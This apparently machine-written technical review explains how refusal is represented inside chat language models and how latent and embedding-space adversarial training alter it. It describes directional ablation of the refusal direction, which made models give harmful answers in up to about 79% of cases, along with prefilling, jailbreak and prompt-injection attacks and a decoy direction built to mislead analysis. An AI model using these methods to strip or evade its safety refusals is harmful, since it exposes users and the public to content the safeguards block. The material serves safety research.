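# How latent and embedding-space adversarial training change the way language models represent refusal

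## What a refusal direction is and how its removal is measured

Developers train chat models such as Llama and Qwen to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. The usual method, supervised safety fine-tuning, shows the model harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two other methods aim to make the model keep refusing under attack by disturbing its internal numbers during that training. Embedding-space adversarial training shifts the numbers that encode the input text, and latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts numbers deeper inside the network. Researchers have mostly studied how these methods change refusal inside the model by finding a direction in its internal space that tracks refusal, deleting that direction while the model runs, and counting how often the model still refuses.

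### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the token's own list. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

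new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer a hidden state, or activation. The small model OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Llama 2 7B, the model in the main controlled comparison of LAT, has 32 layers. A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space.

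A language model produces one hidden state per token at each layer, so researchers looking for refusal have to choose which ones to examine. Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Most studies use the hidden state at the last of these tokens, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first token of its reply.

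### Finding the direction and deleting it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method for finding a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states within each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector, called the difference in means, is a candidate refusal direction. They computed one for every layer and every template position after the request, then kept the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts. Deleting it had to reduce refusal of harmful requests without much changing the model's behavior on harmless ones, and adding it had to cause refusal. For Llama 2 7B the best candidate came from layer 14 at the last token, and for Llama 3 8B from layer 12 at the fifth token from the end. Because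 the direction is chosen by search, the best layer and token position for one model may not be the best for a retrained copy of it.

Directional ablation deletes the vector. Scale the refusal direction to length 1 and call it r. For any hidden state x, the product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that part:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations average (1, 2) on harmless prompts and (4, 6) on harmful ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation x = (5, 5) has r·x = 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. In a real model, Arditi and colleagues apply this subtraction at every layer and every token, so the model's activations never have a component along r.

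"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Ablation mostly preserved general ability. Scores consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but other benchmark results stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original for every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

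The size of the effect varied a lot. On the HarmBench test set of 159 harmful requests, a permanent version of the same edit raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B. In Llama 2 7B, the share after the edit was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit removes refusal but leaves instruction-following intact, so the model may still follow the Llama 2 system prompt's explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. Comparing refusal rates for Llama 2 across studies therefore requires knowing whether that prompt was present.

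### Why zero may be the wrong value

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, assuming that zero means "no refusal", but this isn't guaranteed. In the example above, the average harmless prompt has r·(1, 2) = 2.2, so an ablated state lies further from the harmful prompts than ordinary harmless prompts do, perhaps in a region where the model's states never fall without ablation.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, derived a correction. They required that edited states have, on average, the same component along r as harmless prompts. Solving for the missing term gives

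x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

where m is the harmless average. The prompt at (5, 5) now lands at (2.12, 1.16), with a component of 2.2, level with the harmless prompts. The difference can be drastic. On Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected edit produced fluent text.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) also attack models by resetting the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero degraded performance in their early tests. Their plots show that harmless prompts sit well away from zero along this direction in Llama 3 8B and much closer to it in Gemma 2B. They offer this as a reason why Arditi and colleagues saw no such damage, but the explanation is incomplete because Arditi and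 colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. The results may also differ because Yu and colleagues delete a separate direction at each layer, while Arditi and colleagues delete the same direction at every layer.

The choice of reset value can confound comparisons between training methods. If one method moves the harmless average further from zero than another, plain ablation pushes the first model's states further out of their usual range, and a change in its refusal rate may reflect general damage to the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), which provides the most direct evidence on LAT, used plain ablation. Its refusal rates and the attack results of Yu and colleagues come from slightly different interventions.

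### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues presented their result as an existence proof and did not claim to have found the best direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, optimizing for vectors whose removal suppressed refusal and whose addition caused it. They found cones of such vectors in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is the set of all combinations, with non-negative weights, of a few perpendicular basis vectors, and every direction inside these cones affects refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone got weaker as the researchers added dimensions.

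Perpendicular directions can still interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, the model's later layers also expressed the difference-in-means vector less. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means vector, whereas combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no improvement. The search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, because they generated its target answers using the difference-in-means direction and trained all their directions on the same targets.

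If refusal has several handles, a model that keeps refusing after the loss of one vector may simply be relying on the others.

### Harmfulness is not refusal

The recipe compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the direction it finds may represent harmfulness as well as refusal. Most chat models refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, which makes the two hard to separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states cluster by harmfulness, so an answered harmful prompt is close to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, they cluster by whether the model refuses, so the same prompt is close to the answered harmless ones. In Llama 2, the paper reports a cosine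 similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also reports a causal test. The researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and permitted only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request the normal answer is "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the paper's forum version pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that carry a refusing sense. This weakens the refusal result, since a push towards negative words would also produce "No", but not the harmfulness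 result, where the push moved the answer away from "No".

Two papers from 2026 report a similar separation in newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, harmful and harmless prompts separate best at layer 9, and only weakly. The residual-stream change that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to this harm signal at every layer, and it grows in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Safety training could therefore change how a model produces refusals without changing how it recognizes harm, and a vector taken at the last template token would mostly reflect the change in how it produces refusals.

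### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

Averaging the differences discards information about how they vary across prompts. To measure that variation, researchers stack the individual differences into a matrix, one row per prompt, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions, ordered so that the first captures as much of the rows' total squared length as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The amount a direction captures is the square of its singular value, and its explained variance is that amount as a share of the total. Stable rank is 1 divided by the first direction's explained variance, so it equals 1 when every row lies along that direction.

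For example, two prompts might have the two-dimensional differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their total squared length is 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20, of which 18 lies along the first axis and 2 along the second. A more spread-out pair of differences would be (3, 3) and (3, −3).

| Rows | Average | Squared length along each axis | Explained variance | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 18 and 2 | 90% and 10% | 1.11 |
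| (3, 3), (3, −3) | (3, 0) | 18 and 18 | 50% and 50% | 2 |

The averages are identical, so both cases give the same refusal direction. Only the SVD shows that the second set is more spread out, with a stable rank of 2 compared with 1.11 for the first.

The result depends on how we build the matrix. If we subtract the average from the first pair of rows before the decomposition, (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain, and all the variance lies along the second axis. The choice of rows also matters. Abbas and colleagues subtract a paired harmless prompt from each harmful prompt, and the two prompts have little to do with each other. A request for hacking code might be paired with a request for health tips. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, instead subtracts the average of all harmless prompts, which keeps the variation among them out of the matrix. The same model would probably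 score as more concentrated by the second method.

Labunets also found that in one small model, OLMo 2 1B, stable rank was higher after training on refusals with more varied opening words, and ablating a single vector then removed less of the refusal. Only an intervention can show that refusal depends on a direction, because a direction could also account for a large share of the variance if the harmful prompts come from one dataset and are phrased alike.

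### Counting refusals

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, scores as answered. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues give the example of an ablated Llama 3 70B that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. Gibberish is also neither, so an ablation that breaks the model can lower the refusal rate without producing any usable harmful answers.

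Judges also make mistakes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their binary jailbreak judge labelled 61–70% of replies to plain harmless prompts as successful attacks, even though these prompts contained no attack.

Models can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) measures this with safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and traces the problem to models overreacting to particular words. For example, one version of Llama 2 replied that a question about how to blow up a balloon was "not meaningful".

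A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero, so it can easily be mistaken for a safe one. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful and harmless prompts with look-alike characters and sent them to four models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama would therefore look slightly safer if only harmful prompts were tested. In plain text, Llama distinguished the two kinds well, refusing 92% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones.

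Zhang and colleagues did not study ablation, but the same check applies to it. To show that a retrained model withstands ablation, researchers also need to test it on harmless prompts under the same ablation, since the ablation itself might make the model refuse indiscriminately. Yu and colleagues report how often their models comply with XSTest prompts, but they use this to measure general ability, separately from the ablation attack.

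### Concentration, resistance and relocation

Training with perturbed hidden states could change refusal in three easily confused ways. One is concentration, where more of the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts lies along one or a few directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can measure this without removing any direction.

A model resists ablation if it still refuses harmful requests afterward while answering harmless ones in readable text. The ablated vector has to come from the retrained model, because a vector computed before the training may no longer match that model's refusal direction. Even a vector from the retrained model is only an estimate from a sample of prompts, and a poor estimate leaves some refusal in place.

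With relocation, refusal comes to depend on a different layer, token position or component without becoming any stronger. This can look like resistance. For example, a researcher might take the vector from layer 14, where it worked for the original model, when the retrained model forms its refusal at layer 20 along another direction. Ablation then fails, even though a vector from layer 20 would have succeeded. Deleting the layer-14 vector at every layer does not help, because it is the wrong vector. Repeating the extraction across layers and positions can distinguish relocation from resistance. Position deserves as much attention as layer, since Zhao and colleagues found that removing the template tokens after the request was enough to make models refuse far fewer harmful prompts.

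How strongly refusal is concentrated along one direction isn't enough to tell whether a model will still refuse after that direction is removed. If refusal lies mostly along one direction, the difference in means can estimate it more easily, and removing it should reduce refusal more. But the direction with the most variance might not be the one that causes refusal, or a weaker second direction might produce refusal once the main one is removed.

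## How training with perturbed embeddings and hidden states works

Adversarial training adds a search to supervised safety fine-tuning. Before each weight update, an algorithm looks for a small change to the prompt, or to the numbers the model computes from it, that would stop the model from refusing. The update then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

Adversarial training is well established for images, where a search can change every pixel slightly. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, so a search over text has to swap whole tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that one such attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. A search over embeddings or hidden states can instead change their values by any amount and use gradients to choose the direction.

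### The min-max objective

Cut the network at some layer, and call everything before the cut f and everything after it g. Then f turns the prompt's embeddings x into hidden states, g turns those into a reply, and the whole model is g(f(x)). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this notation for both kinds of training:

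Embedding-space training: minimize over θ the sum over prompts of max L(g(f(x + δ)), y)

LAT: minimize over θ the sum over prompts of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In both, θ is the model's weights, y is the desired reply, and the loss L is large when the model gives y a low probability. The inner maximization finds the shift δ, with length ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization finds the weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible.

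The two formulas are the same except that embedding-space training adds δ to the input of f, while LAT adds it to the output. LAT can therefore train on hidden states that no real prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger by changing hidden states. They hoped to improve behavior on unforeseen inputs and were not trying to defend against someone who can edit hidden states. Directional ablation edits hidden states, so resistance to it would be a side effect of this training.

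Both losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to replies, so any change in how it represents refusal would be a side effect of training.

### One training step

The earlier harmful prompt at (5, 5) has a component of 7 along the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). We assume that the model refuses whenever this component exceeds 6 and that the limit ε is 2.

The search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In this example that direction is −r, because moving against r makes refusal less likely. A step of length 1.5 gives δ = (−0.9, −1.2). A second step gives (−1.8, −2.4), whose length of 3 exceeds the limit of 2, so the search projects δ back into the allowed ball by shrinking it to (−1.2, −1.6). The shifted state is (3.8, 3.4), its component along r is 5, and the model no longer refuses. Papers call this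 procedure projected gradient descent even when, as here, it increases the loss.

Next, the training algorithm holds δ fixed and updates the weights to make refusal more likely at the shifted state. As a result, the model could refuse at a lower threshold, move harmful prompts further along r, or rely on a second direction as well. A lower threshold brings some harmless prompts closer to refusal, which is one reason most versions also train on ordinary conversations.

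In a real network the gradient changes as δ moves, so the search needs more steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical configuration for LAT. The limit on δ is 6.0, and each search takes 16 gradient steps to perturb the embeddings and the hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24. Four weight updates follow each search.

The optimized shifts differ greatly from random noise of the same size. Llama 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In a space that large, a random shift of length 2 typically changes the component along any given direction by about 0.03, whereas the optimized shift in the example changed it by 2. Some papers nevertheless call these shifts noise. Abbas and colleagues do, and they initially expected LAT to disperse the refusal feature. That expectation makes more sense for random noise than for shifts that all push against refusal.

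Casper and colleagues included random shifts of equal length as a control. In image classification, LAT produced all of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In text classification, LAT did not always beat the random shifts. A later method, in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), trains with noise by adding a normalized random vector to selected hidden layers. After 20 training steps, it interpolates between the new and original weights.

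### Continuous adversarial training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues named their embedding-space method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Their search is targeted: it looks for shifts that make one particular harmful reply likely, where the general objective above only makes the desired reply unlikely. The weight update then minimizes a loss with three parts:

−log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful reply | x + δ) − log P(helpful reply | harmless prompt)

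The first term pulls the model toward refusing, the second pushes it away from the harmful reply, and the third preserves its usefulness. This combination comes from R2D2, where a model trained without the third term could end up refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely switch off the first two terms once those terms fall below a cutoff. They also tested a variant, CAPO, which replaces the utility data with a comparison to the original model's probabilities.

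The attack shifts each prompt token's embedding separately, by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. It finds the shifts in ten steps using only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount at each step. The main result in 2024 was that models trained this way also resisted attacks made of real text, and the training took about 1/299 as much computation as R2D2.

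### Untargeted and targeted latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, in which the search maximizes the loss on desirable text. In their language-model experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight trojans (keywords that trigger a nonsense reply). They then trained on 10,000 desirable examples while shifting the hidden states at layer 4 of 32. To keep the shifted states realistic, they clipped them to the range of values found in the current batch.

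The experiments measured how well the model predicted held-out desirable and undesirable text, and did not test jailbreaks. With data from BeaverTails, a collection of replies labelled harmful or harmless, latent adversarial training (LAT) achieved better trade-offs than embedding-space training when forgetting undesirable text, but worse ones when removing trojans. In some configurations, every method, including the random control, entrenched a trojan further.

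An untargeted search can succeed by making the model produce anything other than the desired reply, including gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific harmful reply to produce. For each harmful prompt they had both a refusal and a harmful answer. The search minimizes

−log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

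and the weight update minimizes the same expression with the two replies swapped, while the shift is still in place. A further loss, on harmless prompts without any shift, either trains the model on helpful replies or penalizes it for departing from its original predictions.

The log(1 − P) form stops at zero when the unwanted reply becomes impossible, so it needs no cutoff. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried it for their "away" term but could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. The two groups trained on different data and perturbed different parts of the network, which may explain why it worked for only one of them.

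Sheshadri and colleagues shifted only the prompt's tokens, because the search and the weight update use different replies. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit, and combined this with embedding-space training. On Llama 3 8B, they tested a prefilling attack, which writes the start of a compliant reply for the model. It succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training without shifts, and 6.8% after the combined method. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. An untargeted version did much worse against prefilling and optimized suffixes, and about as well or slightly worse against most other attacks. They did not train Llama 3 with embedding shifts alone, so these figures don't show how much the hidden-state shifts contributed on their own.

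The studies of refusal therefore use "LAT" for different training methods. Abbas and colleagues used the untargeted method at layer 4 of Llama 2 7B. Yu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, which was trained with the targeted method at several layers. If the two studies disagree about LAT, this difference in training could be the reason.

The refusals used for training also vary. Xhonneux and colleagues always used "Sorry, I can't do that", while Sheshadri and colleagues had Llama 2 write the refusals. Labunets found that more varied refusal openings left a small model's refusal less concentrated. A difference in geometry between models trained with these two methods could therefore come from the wording of the refusals rather than the perturbations.

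### Training with the refusal direction removed

In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues replace the gradient search with directional ablation. They argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst shift a search would find and takes far less computation.

Every four training steps, the algorithm runs the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and computes the difference between their mean hidden states at each layer. It recomputes this direction because the model's internal space changes as its weights do. For half of the training on harmful prompts, chosen at random, the algorithm removes the direction from the hidden states and trains the model to refuse anyway. For the other half, it leaves the hidden states unchanged so that the model also keeps refusing under normal conditions. It never removes the direction on harmless prompts,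 which it pairs with helpful answers.

The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 prompts from XSTest. Yu and colleagues tried four ablation probabilities from 0.25 to 1 and settled on 0.5. Removing the direction only in the last 50% or 75% of layers often gave the most stable training. The finished model runs without any ablation.

The paper is unclear about how it removes the direction. Its loss function and pseudo-code subtract the whole difference in means from each harmful prompt's hidden state. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this moves the average harmful prompt from (4, 6) to the harmless average, (1, 2). But the text describes the operation as plain ablation, without the harmless-average correction. The choice matters more when the operation runs at many layers, because subtractions accumulate in the residual stream, while projecting out the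 same direction twice has the same effect as doing it once.

ReFAT needs no backward passes to find its perturbation, which makes it much cheaper. Yu and colleagues compare the number of passes through the model for each method:

| Method | What training perturbs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | The refusal direction in hidden states | 1.5 | 1 |
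| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Hidden states | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | Text | 2,566 | 6 |

CAT's 11 passes are its ten search steps plus the weight update. ReFAT's extra half pass fits the settings for Llama 3 8B, where 64 prompts every four steps average 16 per step, half of a batch of 32. Yu and colleagues say R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio counts only forward passes. By the totals in the table, R2D2 needs about 1,030 times as many passes as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT each need about 9 times as many.

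*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, DeepRefusal, which computes the direction once, before training, and then ablates it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to recover and refuse.

Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction during training but found it unstable. The new vectors often failed the addition and removal tests that Arditi and colleagues use to select a direction. ReFAT does not run these tests on its new vectors, so later in training it may be removing directions that no longer control refusal. A fixed direction has a different weakness, because the model can satisfy the training objective by moving refusal off that one vector. Removing a new vector computed from the finished model might still stop it from refusing.

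### Representation rerouting

Representation rerouting acts more directly on hidden states. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) run harmful text through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training. Their loss is the cosine similarity between the two sets of hidden states, with negative values counted as zero. Minimizing it pushes the new hidden states toward being perpendicular to the old ones. If the original state were (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) would have zero loss. On harmless text, a second loss penalizes the distance between the new and old states. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts to equal weight on both.

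This method has no inner maximization because it doesn't search for a damaging perturbation. Its loss specifies how the hidden states should change, whereas the losses in CAT and LAT specify only the reply, and the hidden states change as a result of training on it.

The harmful text also differs, since Zou and colleagues often drop the user's request and keep only the harmful answer, so that training targets the states that produce such answers. To protect the existing refusal mechanism in Llama 3, they add refusals to the text whose hidden states should stay the same. A rerouted model may therefore keep much of its old refusal direction and gain a separate barrier that operates after refusal has failed. This barrier often produces gibberish, for which Xie and colleagues criticize the method.

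In 2024, rerouting reduced the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several later methods keep the embedding search but start it from different prompts. *MixAT* (2025) first rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then searches for perturbations of the paraphrase's embeddings. In Zephyr 7B, at least one of several attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests after CAT, 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone, and 15.0% after combining the two. Some models also refused more harmless requests after the combined training. Llama 3 8B's score on XSTest, which tests for this, fell from 98.0% to 40.0%.

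*MixAT* also shows how uncertain such scores are. It reports 63.6% on XSTest for a released Llama 3 8B LAT model, while Yu and colleagues report 98.0% for what appears to be the same model. The scoring may explain the gap, because Yu and colleagues used judges that other researchers had trained to assess whether replies are safe. The two papers nearly agree on the original Llama 3, at 98.0% and 97.2%.

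Models that withstand optimized attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training sets that cover too little of natural language. They start with a harmful answer and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to generate prompts that might lead to it. For each type of harm, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 most effective, and run CAT on those. They also set ε to infinity, which removes the limit on the size of the perturbation and eliminates the projection step, so only the number of search steps restrains the perturbation.

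Other work changes the loss or the training data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attack unchanged and gives more weight to the examples where the model does worst. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements about personality. The method searches for perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements, then updates the weights to train it to disagree.

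He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step search takes up about two-thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, they run the search on a smaller copy of the model, with 25% of its MLP neurons removed, and apply the resulting shifts to the full model. They also freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the hidden states. Together these changes cut computation per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. Correcting only the last token's hidden state was not enough, because attention carries the effects of shifts at earlier tokens into it. The experiments all used classifiers, so they did not test refusal in chat models.

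Training with perturbed embeddings doesn't always work better than training with text. *SecPO* (2026) compares the two as defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on a fixed set of text attacks left a 1.8% attack success rate. Training with six versions of the embedding attack, which differed in where they applied the shifts and how long the search ran, left rates between 2.2% and 7.0%.

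## A controlled comparison of refusal geometry in Llama 2

The most direct evidence of how perturbation training affects refusal comes from Abbas and colleagues, who compared three versions of Llama 2 7B in work presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop on trust in language models. They kept the base model, prompts, layer and token position the same, so any difference in geometry should come from the training. They expected latent adversarial training (LAT) to spread refusal over more directions and concluded that it had concentrated refusal instead, though their results support a more complicated description.

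### The three models

The baseline was Llama-2-7B-chat as released, which had learned to refuse during Meta's safety training. For the other two versions, Abbas and colleagues used code published by Casper and colleagues to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. They trained one adapter while shifting the input embeddings and the other while shifting the residual stream at layer 4.

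The choice of layer 4 also came from Casper and colleagues, who did not base it on the layer's effect on refusal. The layer sweep in their appendix used a 24-layer text classifier, where layer 3 worked best.

To measure refusal, Abbas and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and paired each with a harmless one from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They recorded each instruction's hidden state at the last token in layer 14 and averaged the 100 paired differences to get each model's refusal vector. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences to get the spectrum, which is the variance explained by each component.

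### The spectrum

Abbas and colleagues reported the first two columns of this table, and the others follow from them.

| Model | First component | Second component | All others | Stable rank | First component's share of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 49.4% | 4.8% | 45.8% | 2.02 | 91% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 51.4% | 2.29 | 90% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 26% | 1.85 | 73% |

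LAT changed the first component very little. The component gained 4.6 percentage points under LAT, which is less than the 5.7 it lost under embedding-space training, and Abbas and colleagues still describe the embedding-trained model as similar in structure to the released one. The changes are also small when expressed as angles. A vector with 49.4% of its squared length along an axis, as in the released model, is about 45° from that axis. The angle is 43° at LAT's 54% and 49° at the embedding-trained model's 43.8%.

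The second component's share is about four times as large in the LAT model as in the other models. The combined share of the components after it fell by 19.8 points, and 15.2 of those points went to the second component. The first two components together cover 74% of the LAT model's total. SVD orders components by size, so no later component can exceed the second. The released model therefore needs at least seven components to reach 74%, and the embedding-trained model needs at least eight.

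This explains why Abbas and colleagues first wrote that LAT encodes refusal in a more distributed way and later, about the same result, that it concentrates refusal. Both descriptions fit. Refusal looks more distributed because the first component's share of the top two fell from 91% to 73%. It also looks more concentrated because the top two together rose from 54% to 74% of the total. The released model's differences resemble a line with wide scatter around it, while the LAT model's are closer to a plane with less scatter.

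Abbas and colleagues also conclude that a single vector approximates refusal better after LAT, and they use this to explain why the LAT model's vector works so well in ablation attacks. Only the small gain in the first component supports this explanation. The growth of the second component, if anything, counts against it, because ablating one vector cannot remove a two-dimensional subspace.

The order of the three models fits the explanation. The embedding-trained model has the highest stable rank and refused most often after ablation of its own vector, and the LAT model is lowest on both. Labunets found the same relationship in OLMo 2 1B. But three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

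It is also unclear how much the spectrum would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Abbas and colleagues give confidence intervals for their refusal rates but not for the spectrum, which comes from one set of 100 pairs and one adapter per method. Resampling the pairs would have shown how much the choice of prompts matters, but finding out whether a 20% second component is typical of LAT would require training several adapters with different random seeds.

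### What the second component could be

The difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt includes much more than refusal. If the pairing has nothing to do with the prompts' content, the average squared length of the differences along any direction v is, in expectation, the sum of three terms:

(gap between the two averages along v)² + variance of harmful prompts along v + variance of harmless prompts along v

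The first component probably lies close to the refusal vector, along which the gap between the averages is large. The second component is perpendicular to the first, so the gap along it would be close to zero. Nearly all of its 20% would then come from variation among the harmful prompts, among the harmless prompts, or both.

Suppose every harmful prompt has the state (10, 0), while half the harmless prompts are at (0, 3) and half at (0, −3). The differences between harmful and harmless states are (10, −3) and (10, 3), so the first axis accounts for 92% of the squared length and the second for 8%. If training doubles the spread of the harmless prompts, to (0, 6) and (0, −6), the split becomes 74% to 26%, close to the 73% to 27% in the LAT model. The harmful prompts haven't moved, and the refusal vector is still (10, 0). A change in how the model represents Alpaca tasks could therefore produce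 much the same pattern as a change in refusal.

Topic is an obvious source of such variation. In a related decomposition of directions computed for nine categories of prompt, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) interprets the first singular vector as the shared refusal signal and the other eight as differences between topics.

The second component might still have to do with refusal. For example, the model might refuse requests for malware in one way and requests for violence in another. If these two groups of prompts were equally large and their difference vectors pointed about 63° apart, they would give the same 73% to 27% split. Separate spectra for the harmful and harmless prompts, or a plot of which prompts lie at each end of the second component, would help to show whether the component is related to refusal, but Abbas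 and colleagues report neither.

They also don't say whether they subtracted the average difference before the decomposition. If they did, even the first component describes only variation among prompts. The large gap between the first two components in the released model suggests they didn't.

### Variance and causal control

A direction may separate harmful from harmless prompts very strongly yet do little to cause refusal. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) deliberately built models with such a direction. They rewrote a small number of MLP neurons so that each one measures the state's component along the refusal direction. When that component is large and positive, the neuron adds a strong signal along a perpendicular direction, the decoy.

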